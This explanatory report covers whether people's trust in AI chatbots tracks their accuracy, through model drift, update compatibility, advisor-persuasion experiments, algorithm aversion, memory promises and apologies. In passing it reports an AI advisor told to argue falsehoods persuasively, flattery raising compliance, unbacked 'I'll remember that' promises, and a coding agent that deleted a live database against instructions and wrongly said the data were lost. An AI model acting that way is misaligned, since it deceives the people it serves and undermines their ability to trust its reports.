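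Those figures come from a revised version of the study, in which half the numbers were prime. In the first version, which spread widely that July, all 500 were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that using only primes had produced much of the apparent decline. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so neither model was really doing the calculation.

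They argued more broadly that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is cheaper, so companies do it regularly, and it affects which abilities the model displays in response to a given prompt.

The revised results support this only in part. A model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50% on the balanced test, but the March version scored 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factor below 30, while most of the numbers Chen and colleagues added have a small factor such as 2, 3 or 5. This probably explains the higher score, because the March version could recognise many of these easier cases. The June version called nearly every number composite, but a different prompt might have made it do better.

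The coding results fit the argument well. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version added formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but software that ran its output directly would have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that hearing an ability is still there is little comfort to users whose usual prompts no longer bring it out.

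Some of the complaints in 2023 may not have reflected any change. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off.

### How a better model can lead to more mistakes

An average score can rise while a model starts to fail at things it used to do well. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure this with the compatibility of an update, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

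compatibility = tasks that both models get right / tasks that the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 tasks and the new one on 85, but on only 70 of the original 80. Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. The new model has fixed 15 of the 20 old errors and made 10 new ones. The effect on the user depends on which answers they check, assuming that a check always catches an error:

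| Answers the user checks | Errors let through with the old model | Errors let through with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 |
| 20 at random | 16 | 12 |
| The old model's 20 weak spots | 0 | 10 |

The update helps people who know nothing about the assistant's errors but hurts the person who had learned exactly where the old model failed. That person still checks 20 answers, although 15 of them are now right. The 10 new errors are among the other 80 answers, which the person had good reason to accept without checking.

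In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether objects were defective, with recommendations from an AI whose errors followed a pattern they could learn. Partway through, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate AI. Participants benefited when the new AI's errors fitted the pattern they knew, but when it made errors on other kinds of object, the human and AI together did worse, even though the AI had improved. The task was much simpler than most work with a chatbot. A chatbot's errors rarely follow such a clear pattern, so its users may know less about when to expect them and be harmed less when they change.

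Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on any of the three high-stakes classification tasks that the researchers tried. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old model got right

A larger λ makes the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers, sometimes at the expense of overall accuracy.

Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of compatibility for a language model. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures imply that the June version got wrong between about 5% and 9% of the questions the March version had answered correctly, so compatibility was between about 91% and 95%. Some of the answers may have changed by chance.

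### What version numbers, release notes and fixed versions reveal

An unchanged name is weak evidence that a model hasn't changed. In a system card for the family that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warns that it keeps working on models after launch, so an older model's scores may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

Release notes help more. In 2023 Willison complained that OpenAI published too little about its changes for anyone to build dependable software on its models. Companies now announce more updates, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps. But release notes can cover only changes that a company knows about, so they miss new faults. Status pages report those, often with little detail. Willison (2025) quotes a September 2025 notice saying that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The 16% figure for the worst hour appeared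 about a week later. Shortly after it was posted on 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) named the affected services but gave no cause.

Developers who use a model through its API can often request a snapshot, a fixed version whose weights are meant to stay the same. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions only because OpenAI offered both as snapshots. Companies eventually withdraw old versions, and at the time OpenAI kept them for only a few months.

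Using a fixed model version protects against some changes but not others. Claude Code's problems in 2026 didn't affect developers who used the API, because Anthropic had changed the product around the model. The faults of 2025 did affect the API, because they were in the servers. A model's settings also affect its performance. According to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, developers choose the reasoning effort separately from the model, from six levels between "none" and "max". In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score on a set of puzzle games when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories. A developer who records only the model's name can't tell later whether a test still applies.

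People who use the ordinary apps usually can't choose a snapshot, but they can keep a few questions with known answers and ask them again after an announced update or a run of odd replies. The list should include tasks the assistant has always got right, because retesting only the tasks it used to get wrong would have missed all 10 new errors in the example above. If the results have clearly changed, users have reason to rely less on their earlier experience.

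## Whether people's trust follows an assistant's accuracy over repeated use

Even if a service never changes, experience with it helps people judge its accuracy only if they find out which answers were right. A programmer whose code crashes finds out at once, but someone who asks for advice about a diet or a career may never know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared these situations. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

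### Five questions and an advisor

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. On average, participants got about half right, no better than guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an "advisor" and answered each again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers gave it an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. They also warned participants that the advisor might sometimes be wrong.

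Over the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by defending the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched. In some groups the screen showed the right answer after each conversation, which is ground-truth feedback because it comes from a source other than the advisor.

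Some people would change an uncertain answer without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimate this as

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

where c is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1. A person who is certain never switches, and one who has no idea switches half the time. The choice of the fifth question therefore has a large effect on the results. In Experiments 1 and 2 it was a question on which the participant felt very unsure. In Experiment 3 it was the one they were surest of among those they had got right.

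The table gives the share of participants who switched to the AI advisor's answer on the fifth question:

| Experiment | Average confidence before the advice | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | 39% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% | 3% |
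| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% | 3% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – | 5% |

The chance figures depend on an assumption, because no group answered a second time without advice. Unsure people may tend to repeat their first answer, and if they do, the advisors influenced them more than the comparison with chance suggests.

### With and without the right answers

In Experiment 1, all 123 participants, who were psychology students, got feedback. The always-right advisor won over 95% of them on the last question and the always-wrong one 61%, so the students did take its record into account. (The half-right advisor's 80% lies between the two, but chance could explain its distance from either.)

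The students could have made much more use of the advisor's record. When a question has only two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can pick the other answer. Yet after seeing on screen four times that the advisor was wrong, most students still switched to its answer, partly because they had little confidence in their own answer to that question. On the fourth question, where they had started out sure, only 35% of the students the same advisor disagreed with switched to its answer.

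A good record also carried a risk. On the fifth question, the advisor argued for a wrong answer with about half the participants, whatever its record. When an advisor that had been right on every earlier question did this, 96% of the students accepted the wrong answer.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 other students and no feedback, and the effect of the advisor's record disappeared. The advisor that had been wrong all four times persuaded 89%, and the one that had been right all four times persuaded 90%.

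The two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It was also a harder test of the advisor's influence, because the advice contradicted a right answer that students felt sure of. Students who got feedback gave up that answer 67% of the time when the advisor had always been right and 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

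About half the students in Experiment 3 got a hint instead of a conversation. The hint was a single message that named an answer without giving reasons. Hints were less persuasive than conversations (17% versus 42% across all conditions), but the source's record of accuracy had a similar effect. With feedback, students followed 25% of the hints from a source that had always been right and 6% from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may therefore learn how far to rely on a chatbot much as they learn whether to follow any other signal, with conversation making the chatbot more persuasive.

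Students without feedback did notice some of the errors. On the first four questions of Experiment 2, when the advisor disagreed with them, 83% switched to its answer if it was the always-right version and 53% if it was the always-wrong version. Afterwards, they estimated that the always-wrong advisor had made more incorrect statements. But they relied on it just as much on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

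Even with feedback, students' stated trust didn't match their reliance. In Experiment 1, most students followed the always-wrong advisor's advice, but shortly afterwards they gave it 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its advice in real life. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, rating honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

### Human advisors, and where trust starts

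In Experiment 4, 263 American adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. All of them got feedback, and their advisors had been right either always or half the time. Over all five questions, people's final answers matched the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the person and the advisor had agreed from the start.

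Participants may have been responding to better arguments, so the gap doesn't show that people trust machines more than other people. The human advisors, like GPT-5, had to defend assigned positions. About half the time they had to argue against their own first answer, and they often knew little about the subject. Even when defending a right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". GPT-5's messages were also four times as long. Participants didn't know in advance which kind of advisor they had, although 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly.

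Only the AI was clearly more persuasive when it had a good record. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

On the experiment's first question, before people had any record to judge by, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisors persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors, rather than building up through good experience.

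The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence against a gain. A rate of 83% leaves little room to rise, and the advisor had an easier task on the first question, where it defended the right answer about 80% of the time, than on the last, where it did so half the time. When the researchers used only first questions where the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, GPT-5's rate rose from 74% to 90% after four right answers. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the result is only just statistically significant. A good record probably adds some trust to an already high level.

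Knowing a subject gave people some protection against wrong answers, but only if they felt sure of their own. In data pooled from the four experiments, the AI was almost as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right if people were 50% confident. If they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points less persuasive when it was wrong. Self-rated expertise made no difference in the first three experiments, though people who said they enjoyed thinking hard were more difficult to persuade. When the advisor's first message flattered participants, the odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement.

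### Which limits matter for ordinary use

GPT-4.5's age is probably not a serious weakness. GPT-5 was also persuasive, and it never abandoned its position in 702 conversations. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 gave way in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer. The use of students is a bigger weakness. Experiment 4 had no group without feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students at one American university.

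The high rates are a poor guide to everyday life because the assistant was instructed to persuade. Ordinary assistants make mistakes, but they aren't usually told to defend a falsehood, and many back down too easily when a user objects. The rates for an advisor that is wrong every time are an even poorer guide to a good assistant that is wrong occasionally. Jones and colleagues point out that the rates could also be too low, since an assistant might be more convincing when its errors are unintentional.

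Participants also had little reason or opportunity to check the assistant's answers. The researchers told them not to look anything up, excluded those who admitted doing so, and paid nothing extra for right answers. Outside the study, someone with money or a deadline at stake can open the documentation. Conversations in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and all five took place in one session, so nobody had time to discover the consequences of bad advice.

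A less obvious limit is that the experiments removed a clue that people often use, which is whether an advisor agrees with them on things they know. With two possible answers, and if the user and the advisor make their errors independently,

rate of agreement = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

where r is the share of the user's own answers that are right and a is the advisor's accuracy. If r is 0.9, a perfect advisor agrees with the user 90% of the time and an always-wrong one 10%, so the user can easily tell them apart. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose four questions of which each participant had got two right and two wrong. That makes r equal to 0.5, and the rate of agreement is then 50% for any advisor.

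Earlier studies found that people could adjust their trust without feedback when they had other clues to an advisor's accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them, which works as long as their shared answers are right. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people guessed the dates of historical events, so they could have recognized an advisor as unreliable if it dated the American constitution to 1450. Such clues can also mislead, because an assistant that adapts to a user's stated beliefs will agree with the user more often without being right more often. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin showing that when people get little feedback, they use rules of thumb that can lead them to rely on an AI too much or too little.

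The result therefore applies best to questions on which users know little and can't easily check the answer, which is often why they consult a chatbot. The same programmer may be able to check some answers easily but not others. When the chatbot suggests scipy.histogram and the code crashes, the programmer sees the mistake, and after a few such crashes will probably check function names. But if the chatbot recommends bins that are too wide, the code runs and produces a chart that looks fine but hides a pattern in the measurements. The programmer might make a hundred such charts without learning anything about how good the chatbot is at choosing bins.

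### Early and late errors

Many experiments on repeated advice use numbers, where people can move part of the way towards a suggestion. Researchers measure reliance as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

which is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants who saw the true result after each task tended to rely more on the AI in the next one. If following the advice had made their estimate worse, they relied on it less the next time. Here good experience did build reliance, possibly because people had started out less willing to accept the advice in full.

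In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology had people estimate jail sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. People trusted the more accurate version of the AI more. Their reported trust in it grew over time, and their actual reliance didn't decline.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues then tested how people respond when a generally good AI advisor makes an occasional mistake. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing the AI's advice. Reported trust fell after an error whether it came early or late in the series, but reliance fell only after an early error. Both recovered quickly once the advice was good again.

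This pattern is fairly sensible, because an error in the second case is half of what a person has seen so far, while an error in the twelfth comes after eleven cases of good advice. But tolerating late errors is risky if the service can change. The first bad answer after months of good ones may be chance or the first sign of a new model or a fault like those in Claude's servers in 2025, and people who have come to trust the assistant are likely to dismiss it.

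But trust may stay low even after an AI improves if users can't judge its accuracy for themselves, according to *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024). In Jones's experiments, trust instead stayed too high when people got no feedback. The cause may be the same, since in both cases people can't see that their first impression is wrong. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found that the seriousness and timing of an error both affect trust. Its 364 participants saw an AI mislabel images in military security and social media settings.

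### Months and years of use

Few studies have followed people for longer than one session. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months. Each time, participants described how they used AI and tried to solve the same four maths problems, with ChatGPT if they wished. These are the main changes:

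| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI every day | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Average rating of AI's reliability (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Say they can check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Say they can solve difficult problems alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Answers to the maths problems that were correct | 75% | 76% | 72% |

Daily use of AI nearly doubled and perceived reliability rose a little, but the answers got no better, and fewer people felt able to check difficult ones. By the third survey, 74% used AI for difficult problems, up from 52%, so they were relying on it most where many of them doubted they could catch its mistakes.

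If people really are losing the ability to check answers, the effect could reinforce itself. In Jones's experiments the feedback came from the screen, but in ordinary use much of it has to come from the user's own checks. A person who can no longer check an answer therefore also loses the means of learning how far to trust the next one. By the third survey, 70% of participants were using AI to check whether something was correct, up from 52%. This can catch slips, but it isn't ground-truth feedback if the same assistant wrote the answer. More encouragingly, the most common routine for hard problems had become to think first, then search the internet, and only then ask ChatGPT.

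The study is too small to establish a decline. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, partly different people each time, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. The fall from 86% to 68% is a change from about 18 of 21 people to 15 of 22, which could easily be chance, although the rise in daily use is too large to explain that way. The study also had no comparison group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues asked people whether they could check an answer but never tested whether they could. A person who answers "no" after six months with ChatGPT may have lost a skill or learned how hard ChatGPT's errors are to spot.

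On the hardest problem, which asked for the most profitable plan under several constraints, confidence rose but accuracy did not. The share of people who asked ChatGPT for help rose from 41% to 64%, and the share who thought the solution was correct rose from 64% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about half. (One table in the study gives the final share of correct answers as 13%, but another lists 11 out of 23, which is 48%.) The gap between confidence and accuracy is less certain than it looks because the confidence question was meant for people who had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figure covers everyone who answered. People also became more confident that they could prove the answer to this problem right, contrary to the general trend.

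People may keep using an assistant for reasons other than trust, so heavy use is weak evidence that they have found it reliable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) finds that people observed using conversational AI continued despite errors when they felt that it let them do more. The findings challenge automation researcher Bonnie Muir's older theory that trust grows step by step as a machine proves reliable and shrinks when it fails.

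Professionals who see the results of a system's decisions may develop a more balanced view. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), also from Kahr's group, reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They had come to trust it even though they could clearly describe its flaws. Inconsistent behaviour disrupted that trust, as did frequent attempts to improve the system, which made it harder to understand and control. The experts also sometimes overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being, so low reliance doesn't necessarily mean a lack of trust. A planning system is much narrower than a chatbot, and its users probably learned much more about its typical errors than most people can learn about ChatGPT's.

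None of this research settles whether long use makes people worse at judging answers. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that most studies cover a single session, and that the longer ones measure how people rely on an AI without testing whether they can still reason well on their own. He reviews an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which a language model improved people's results but left them overconfident about how well they had done. A more direct test would follow the same people for months, with and without an assistant, and regularly give them answers with planted errors. Hümmer and colleagues suggest using planted errors in future studies.

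Any loss of skill may also depend on how people use the help. De Jong cites a study by Riedl and Bogert that followed chess players who could get AI feedback on their games. Some improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use it.

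## Whether people trust a machine more when it seems to learn from its mistakes

Most experiments on whether people forgive a machine that learns from its mistakes have used forecasting programs, not chatbots. They build on *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even though its forecasts were more accurate than their own.

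### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

In three of the five studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated the percentile at which that person would perform among classmates. A statistical model made estimates from the same facts. Most participants began with 15 practice applicants and, depending on their group, saw how accurate their own estimates, the model's or both had been. They then chose whose estimates would determine their bonus on ten more applicants. In the other two studies, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers.

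People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's for the applicants and 90 to 97% larger for the airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's and a human's practice estimates, 83% saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, these participants were less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen it perform.

People may have expected too much of the model. In one airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen it perform guessed 15. It actually ranked about six correctly. Seeing the model perform therefore made people's expectations more realistic, but it also led them to make worse choices.

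Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. They were probably right, but this was a poor reason to rely on their own estimates, because nobody got feedback during the ten paid estimates. Practice hadn't helped much either. In the study where all 206 participants practised alongside the model, their average error was 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards, while the model's was 22.6 both times.

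Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people might accept algorithms more readily if they believed that algorithms could learn. Other researchers then tested this.

### Showing that an algorithm improves

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, asked 452 Americans to imagine managing a call centre and estimate how many calls would come in on a given day. After eight practice rounds, participants made an estimate that affected their pay, saw an advisor's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers described the advisor as either "Prediction Software" or an "Industry Expert". Some participants had also seen the advisor's estimates during the practice rounds, each followed by the true number of calls.

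One version of the advisor improved steadily, with its error falling from 12.0% in the first round to about 4.5% in the eighth. The other version's error stayed around 5.5% and was also 4.5% in the eighth round. The table shows the average weight of advice, meaning how far people moved from their own estimate towards the advisor's:

| What participants had seen of the advisor | Software | Human expert |
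|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 58% |
| Eight estimates without steady improvement | 40% | 64% |
| Eight estimates that steadily improved | 64% | 55% |

People relied on the software much less after watching it make errors without improving, but most of that drop disappeared when the software visibly improved. They relied more on the improving software even though its average error over the eight rounds was larger (6.3% against 5.5%). It was sensible to give more weight to its recent record, because people needed advice only for the ninth round and the software's last three errors were all below 5%.

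In a trial run with other people, their own estimates were off by 5.5% on average, the same as the software that didn't improve. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is 50%. By that standard, the 40% weight people gave the software that hadn't improved was slightly too low, and they relied too much on software they had never seen at work.

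When neither improved, the difference between the software and the human expert was only marginally significant. Berger and colleagues also excluded 184 of the 636 people who finished, for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering unusually quickly or slowly.

### Describing an algorithm as one that learns

Describing a machine as learning can also increase people's trust in it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, ran seven preregistered studies with 200 to 800 participants each. In one study, people rated their trust in a psychologist or an algorithm that had judged personalities correctly 80% of the time. They trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62 out of 7) and thought the psychologist much better able to learn from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48).

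In another study, 300 people chose between a psychologist's and an algorithm's judgement of someone's personality, with a possible $1 bonus for choosing the accurate one. They got no information about the psychologist's record, and the information about the algorithm's record varied:

| What people learned about the algorithm | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| It was right 80% of the time | 50.5% |
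| Its accuracy had risen from 60% to 70% to 80% over a year | 66.3% |

The preference for the improving algorithm may have been reasonable. The figures covered its first three months, first six months and first year. If it made about the same number of judgements in each half of the year, 70% accuracy over the first six months and 80% over the whole year imply 90% in the second half. Its next judgement was therefore probably more likely to be correct than that of an algorithm with a constant accuracy of 80%.

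In a study of art appraisal, participants could rate the quality of an artwork themselves or leave the rating to an algorithm. They could earn a small bonus if the rating was close to an expert's. When the researchers called it an "algorithm", 43.6% of participants chose it, compared with 66.7% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm", although participants had no evidence that it had ever improved. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) also found, in five later studies with 1,167 participants, that people used algorithms more for financial and healthcare tasks when the algorithms were labeled as learning.

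The size of the effect depends on the setting. When Reich and colleagues presented 800 people with a slower improvement, from 55% to 65% over more than two years, preference for an algorithm over an art curator rose only from 41 to 48 on a scale where 50 meant no preference.

Labeling most chatbots "machine learning" would be misleading, because machine learning produced their weights but those weights usually stay fixed while people use them. It is also less clear that people should trust chatbots more. In Dietvorst's studies, people lost money by rejecting a better forecaster, but in experiments by Jones and colleagues, people readily accepted GPT-5's advice before seeing any record of its accuracy.

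### What users believe about chatbots' learning

Some users think that a chatbot learns from them in ways it doesn't. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews about memory features that store text and retrieve it later. Participants commonly believed that memory adds conversations to the model's training data. One asked whether the company relabelled past chats and trained the model on them. Companies may do something like this with some chats, but separately from the memory feature.

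*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that some participants weren't sure whether opting out of training really stopped it, and some feared that their intimate disclosures might appear in other people's chats.

Someone who thinks that every chat trains the model may assume that correcting a mistake fixes the answer for everyone. The interviews show that some people hold such beliefs, but not how many do or whether they check answers less. Researchers could test this directly by asking people what they expect to happen after they correct a chatbot, then having them ask it the same question in a new conversation and observing whether they check the answer.

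### When "I'll remember that" is true

Suppose the programmer tells a chatbot that SciPy has removed scipy.histogram, and it replies, "Thanks, I'll remember that and won't use it again." The model generates this sentence like any other text, and writing it doesn't store anything. How long the promise holds depends on where the correction goes:

| Where the correction goes | How long "I'll remember that" holds | How to check |
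|---|---|---|
| Only the current conversation | Until the conversation ends or the software drops the message | Ask again in a new conversation |
| A saved memory or an agent's notes | As long as the software keeps the note and adds it to the context when relevant | Look for the note, then ask again in a new conversation |
| Data for later training | Possibly from a later version onwards, for all users | Ask again after a new release, though a better answer won't show what caused it |

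"I won't use it again" is a stronger promise, and a chatbot can rarely guarantee it, because a model can repeat a mistake even when the correction is in its context.

The model often can't know whether its promise is true. If a background process later reviews chats to decide what to keep, as ChatGPT's now does, that decision hasn't been made when the model replies. The model also can't tell whether the company will select the conversation for training. It can give a better answer if it has just saved a note and received confirmation, or if the system prompt describes the memory feature and its current settings.

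Models sometimes describe the effects of their training correctly. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of risky choices that never described the pattern. The model then described itself as inclined to take risks. But this was a broad tendency already in the model's weights, while keeping a promise to remember depends on software outside the model.

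Chatbots can be wrong about that software. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his company's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent apologised and said the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it. A claim that a chatbot keeps nothing can also be wrong, because memory features may save details without an instruction from the user or the model.

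Researchers could measure how reliable such promises are by giving a chatbot several hundred corrections, half with memory switched on and half with it off. They would record whether it promised to remember each correction, then test whether it had by asking about the same point in a new conversation. If the chatbot promised equally often with memory on and off, users couldn't tell from a promise whether it had kept the correction, and the promise might only be learned politeness.

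### Apologies, self-correction and announced updates

A chatbot can gain trust by correcting itself even if it hasn't learned anything. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about food or sleep, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

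Corrections from Drew, Dr. Kerry and the web page reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry made the correction and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of Drew's expertise showed a similar gap. One participant who saw Drew correct itself wrote, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew."

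The researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew's self-correction wasn't evidence that it had become more accurate. It may still be reasonable to prefer a chatbot that admits errors, because it gives users a chance to find out about them. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but they compared ratings only after the correction and had no group in which Drew made no error. Their results show that self-correction was better for Drew's reputation than an outside correction, but they don't rule out that the error did some harm.

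Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people pairs of chatbot apologies for three mistakes: career advice based on a gender stereotype, an invented reference and a wrong reservation time. Some apologies were a bare "I'm sorry", some expressed sympathy and some explained the cause. Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured sympathy for the stereotyped advice and had no clear preference for the invented reference.

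In every scenario, the chatbot then fixed its mistake and the fictional user was satisfied. The study therefore measured which apologies people liked and didn't measure whether they would check the next reference. The researchers also wrote the explanations, so the preference doesn't show that a chatbot's own account of a mistake is accurate.

A serious apology between people usually includes a commitment to change, according to the philosopher Nick Smith, whose work Ashktorab and colleagues draw on. People may therefore hear a promise to improve in a chatbot's "I'm sorry" even if the chatbot doesn't make one.

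People seem sceptical when an AI explicitly promises to do better. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, 300 people identified shapes or animals with a simulated AI that was accurate at first, then made many mistakes, then became accurate again. Before the last phase, some participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility or promised to do better. Others read that its model had been updated, and the rest saw no message.

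Trust recovered most after the announced update, rising above its original level, although the AI was equally accurate in every group. An apology was the next most effective, then a promise, and a denial was the least effective. With five conditions and two tasks, each group had only about 30 people, but the pattern was the same in both tasks.

People may be right to take an update more seriously than an assistant's promise to improve, because new weights can change a model's answers for everyone. But an update can also introduce errors on tasks the old model did well, so it is a better reason to test the assistant again than to trust it more.

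Messages also seem to lose their effect when the mistakes continue. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people in which a robot apologised, denied its mistakes, explained them or promised to be trustworthy. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored trust. In *Robot*, a University of Michigan article about the study, Connor Esterwood, one of the researchers, advises that robots should master a task before trying to regain trust. A chatbot's apologies may likewise stop working if it apologises for recommending scipy.histogram and recommends it again the next day.

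### When apparent learning deserves trust

Apparent learning is a good reason for trust when it helps predict the next answer. The improving software in Berger's experiment met that standard because its recent errors were smaller. Drew's scripted correction and the "machine learning" label on the art algorithm did not. People with no other information could understandably use the label as a clue, since some algorithms do improve with use, but chatbot users can often get better evidence.

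A chatbot saying "I'll remember that" is, by itself, little reason to trust it more in later conversations. There is more reason if the chatbot has a working memory feature and the user can see the saved correction. An agent's notes are even stronger evidence if the user can check that the agent opens them in its next session.

The programmer can also test what has changed by starting several new conversations and asking in each how to sort measurements into bins, without mentioning the correction. In ChatGPT, the programmer can compare these answers with those from unpersonalized temporary chats. If the chatbot consistently avoids scipy.histogram in ordinary chats but not in temporary ones, stored text about the programmer is probably responsible. If it avoids the function in both, the company may have changed the model or its software, or the original mistake may have been rare.

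A question about another function that SciPy has removed would show whether the improvement goes beyond the one mistake that the programmer corrected.

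## A way to revise trust, worked through with numbers

The programmer can find out in a few new conversations whether a chatbot still recommends scipy.histogram, but also has to decide how carefully to check everything else it writes. One way is to count the errors among checked answers, use the count to estimate an error rate, and weigh that rate against the harm a mistake would do. Researchers have tested parts of this method, mostly in simulations and short experiments.

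### A record for each kind of task

The record needs a separate line for each kind of task. The programmer might have one for function names, one for choices such as the width of bins, and one for explanations of statistics. Four or five lines are probably enough, since a record split into forty would have hardly any data in each line.

Each line holds two numbers: n, the number of answers checked, and e, the number that were wrong. An answer that merely looked right doesn't count, because people learn how far to rely on an assistant mainly by finding out which answers were right, as Jones and colleagues showed. The estimate is then

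estimated error rate = (e + 1) / (n + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before any checks, every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Statisticians call this a Beta(1,1) prior, and it has the same effect as having already seen one right answer and one wrong one. If the programmer has checked 20 function names and found one error, the estimate is 2/22, or about 9%. That is higher than the raw 5% because 20 answers are not much evidence. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

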